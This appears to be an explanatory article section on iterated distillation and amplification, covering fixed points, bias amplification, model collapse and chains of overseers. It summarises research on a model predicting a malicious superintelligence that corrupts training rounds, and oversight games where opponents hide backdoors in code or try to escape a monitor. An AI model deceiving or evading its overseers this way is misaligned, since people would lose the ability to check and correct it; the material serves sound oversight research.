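A model no longer needs a tree of subtasks to handle a book-length task. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while Google's Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, could read millions, enough for several novels. Decomposition is still relevant to tasks that people cannot judge as a whole, even if a model can read all the material at once.

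### Later systems that use the name

Some developers have since used the name IDA for loops that do not imitate a human. Deep Cogito amplifies its models by having them reason at length, check their answers or produce several responses, and then trains them on the results. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. The aim was for the model to internalize its reasoning instead of searching longer for each answer.

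Deep Cogito argues that the overseer's intelligence does not limit this kind of training. In the original proposal, however, human judgement also defines what counts as a good answer. Without a human or some other check, a model could become more consistent or persuasive without becoming more accurate. The company says it uses the method for all subjects, including those where answers are hard to verify. When it released its first models in April 2025, it published scores for the finished models but not for each round, so the results do not show whether any kind of mistake became more common over the rounds.

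In *SAGE-32B*, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) have a student model attempt tasks that involve software tools. A stronger model criticises and corrects the failed attempts, and the student then trains on the corrected versions. In its standard mode, the finished model scored higher than a comparable Qwen model on five of six benchmarks, but lower on the mathematics benchmark MATH (78.9 per cent compared with 82.3). Jha and colleagues attribute the lower score to training for strict tool use. Their loop also has an outside check that an overseer comparing transit designs would lack, because the software environment shows whether an attempt succeeded.

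### Whether the loop has a single end point

If training goes on until nothing changes, X gives exactly the answers that its overseer gives with copies of X as assistants:

X = Amp(X)

A model with this property is a fixed point of the loop. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that in theory the loop has only one fixed point if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the question above it and no chain of questions goes on forever or leads back to its start.

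With perfect distillation, the end point doesn't depend on what X believed at the start, for the same reason as in repair. H answers the simplest questions without X, and those answers determine the answers to the next simplest questions, and so on up the tree. The end point could still be bad, because it includes any mistake that H makes consistently.

When questions are circular, the loop can settle on more than one set of answers. Suppose an intruder may have altered the logs of a server and a router. Because the two logs agree, H decides whether the server's log is reliable by asking whether the router's is, and vice versa. If X starts by trusting both logs or distrusting both, it will keep that view, and running more rounds cannot establish whether it is right.

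An overseer that puts the original question to three copies of X and takes the majority answer has the same problem. If each copy says "yes" with probability p, the next X says "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. Starting at 60 per cent, this rises to 65, 72, 80 and 90 per cent over four rounds. Starting at 40 per cent, it falls to 35, 28, 20 and 10 per cent. A small difference in the first model's probability of saying "yes" therefore decides the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

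Some circular questions are harmless. In the 2018 shortest-path task, H answered "What is the first point on the path from x to y?" partly by asking X the same question. H could also try a random neighbour of x, check that a proposed point was next to x, and compare distances. These steps gave the loop new information, so it could improve on X's previous answer.

### A model that predicts itself

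A language model learns to predict text, so it may also predict where the text came from. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training a model on its own outputs would make it more likely to predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would. It might even predict what the finished version of itself would write.

They think it could be harmless for an early model to predict the result of the whole amplification process. If it predicts correctly, it gives the answers that training was going to reach anyway, so the process would be faster and as safe as before.

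But the model might predict something else, such as a malicious superintelligence pretending to take part in the process. Later models would then try to predict the result of a process that included this behaviour, so one such model could corrupt every round after it.

If the loop has several possible end points, early models' predictions may also affect which one it reaches. Hubinger and colleagues imagine models that favour end points that make the world easier to predict, which could be very unsafe. Making each subquestion strictly simpler than the question it came from would prevent this by leaving only one end point, but the researchers doubt that people can always produce such subquestions. Training also stops after a limited number of rounds, so an early prediction might affect the result even if more rounds would have corrected it.

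### How repeated learning amplifies a bias

A model's answers reflect its own biases as well as the data it learned from. If each model is biased towards a certain kind of answer and the next model learns from its answers, this bias can grow until it outweighs the original evidence.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, studied this with iterated learning, a framework that cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages and other parts of culture change. Every learner starts with the same prior, P₀(h), which gives a probability to each hypothesis h. It sees examples d from the previous learner and updates by Bayes' rule:

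P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P₀(h)

Each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that, after enough generations, the learners settle on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. The peak may be a local one, so the hypothesis need not be the most probable under the prior.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every learner starts by thinking a wrong rule is five times as likely as the right one. Each sees three examples, and each example has an 80 per cent chance of fitting the rule that produced it. A learner chooses the right rule only if all three examples fit it. If the first teacher knows the right rule, its student chooses it 51 per cent of the time. By the fifth generation the figure is about 5 per cent, and it eventually settles at 1.6 per cent. Each learner's prior gave the right rule about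 a 17 per cent chance, so repeated learning has made the bias against it much stronger than it was in any one learner.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory with a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. In each generation, a language model inferred a rule from examples and then wrote new examples for the next generation. To create a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The models increasingly concluded that the screen did not turn on the light. This bias usually grew faster when the hint was stronger and the evidence weaker.

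A further test measured whether the final rule still explained the eight examples given to the first model. In some runs, the model only passed examples on to the next generation. In others, the model in each generation also checked its rule against the original eight examples, either by itself or with correct feedback from a program.

| Model | No checking | Model checks itself | Program checks |
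|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older version) | 4.8 of 8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer version) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | not available | 6.5 |

Correct feedback worked best in every case. These models are old, but the comparison between methods matters more here than the exact scores. In IDA, the overseer provides a check by working out each answer before X learns it. But the overseer includes H′ and copies of X, so it is more like a model checking itself than a program with access to the truth.

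Repeated rounds can also amplify a bias that nobody introduced on purpose. When Ren and colleagues had a model invent acronyms over several generations, it drifted towards common words. In runs that started with 4 to 10 common words among 20 examples, the share of common words ended at 92.5 to 97.5 per cent. Passing on only the less common words held it to between 25 and 50 per cent, but developers can only filter out a bias they have noticed.

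Training by reward can have the same effect. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B over many rounds on its own responses, with another model judging which were more helpful. The responses became much longer than those from ordinary reward training. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a much stronger preference for short answers made the responses less helpful.

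Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with their book summaries. After repeated reward training, the model strongly favoured openings in which a character "reflects" on something. They therefore started each new round of reward training from the latest model trained by imitation instead of the previous reward-trained model. IDA developers could similarly train each X from the same base model. This would stop quirks from passing between rounds through the model's parameters, but not through the overseer's answers. Any bias in the base model would also return every round.

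### Losing the rare cases

Repeated learning can also remove good answers. If two hypotheses are both acceptable and the prior slightly favours one, the other may disappear. Ren and colleagues compare this with model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023 as a "curse of recursion". In model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the less common parts of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the original data alongside the new data prevents the collapse.

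Chance alone can cause this, even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training questions are about routers. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new questions, and the next model trains only on those. The new set might contain 7 questions about routers, or 14. If a set ever contains none, no later set will either. Router questions disappear within 100 rounds about 82 per cent of the time, and eventually disappear 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining 1 per cent, every question is eventually about routers.

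If each model instead trains on all the data so far, the original ten questions always stay in the training data. The share of questions about routers typically ends up about a quarter of a percentage point above or below its original 1 per cent, no matter how many rounds are run.

In IDA, the original data most worth keeping are the questions, including the rare ones. Keeping everything would be a mistake, because old answers come from weaker overseers and some of H's early decisions go out of date. If developers keep the questions, they can replace the old answers and add new decisions from H without losing whole topics.

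### Chains of overseers

Each round also involves choosing how much more capable to make the new model. If it is much more capable than the old one, the old one may be unable to oversee it. Smaller steps make each round safer, but they take more rounds, and a failure in any round could ruin the result.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated the best compromise. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and measure skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the guard has rating G and the opponent H (here a rating, not the human), the guard wins with probability

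1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model has a rating for general ability and separate ratings for playing guard and for playing opponent in each game. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If it succeeds, the stronger model becomes the guard for the next link. Suppose the final opponent is 500 points above the first guard in general ability, and that between equally capable models the guard has a 200-point advantage. Extra general ability helps both sides equally. The formula then gives these results:

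| Links in the chain | Chance that one link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two links are best in this case. Adding a third makes each link safer, but not by enough to offset having one more link that could fail. If the guard's advantage is very large, the best chain has links of about 174 points each. If the guard has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single link is best.

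Engels and colleagues measured how language models performed in four games. In Mafia, five players try to identify the one secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for hidden flaws in programs, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The researchers then estimated how often the best chain would succeed when the final opponent was 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

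| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who chose at random in Debate would be right half the time, so the result there is weaker than it looks. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of links increases with the gap, because extra general ability helps guards more than opponents. In Backdoor Code, extra general ability helps opponents more, so two links are best for a middle range of gaps, but one is best when the gap is large.

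Nobody ran these chains; Engels and colleagues tested single links and multiplied their probabilities of holding, which assumes that links fail independently. If two links each hold 43 per cent of the time, both hold 18 per cent of the time when they are independent. That figure could be as high as 43 per cent if they tend to fail together, or close to zero if each tends to fail when the other holds. The opponents were also following instructions to resist oversight, so the estimates do not apply to models that make only ordinary mistakes.

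IDA should give the guard an extra advantage, because its overseer is many copies of the old model working with H or H′, rather than a single copy. In the example with a 500-point gap, an extra 200 points for the guard would raise the best success rate from 18 to about 50 per cent, using three links instead of two.
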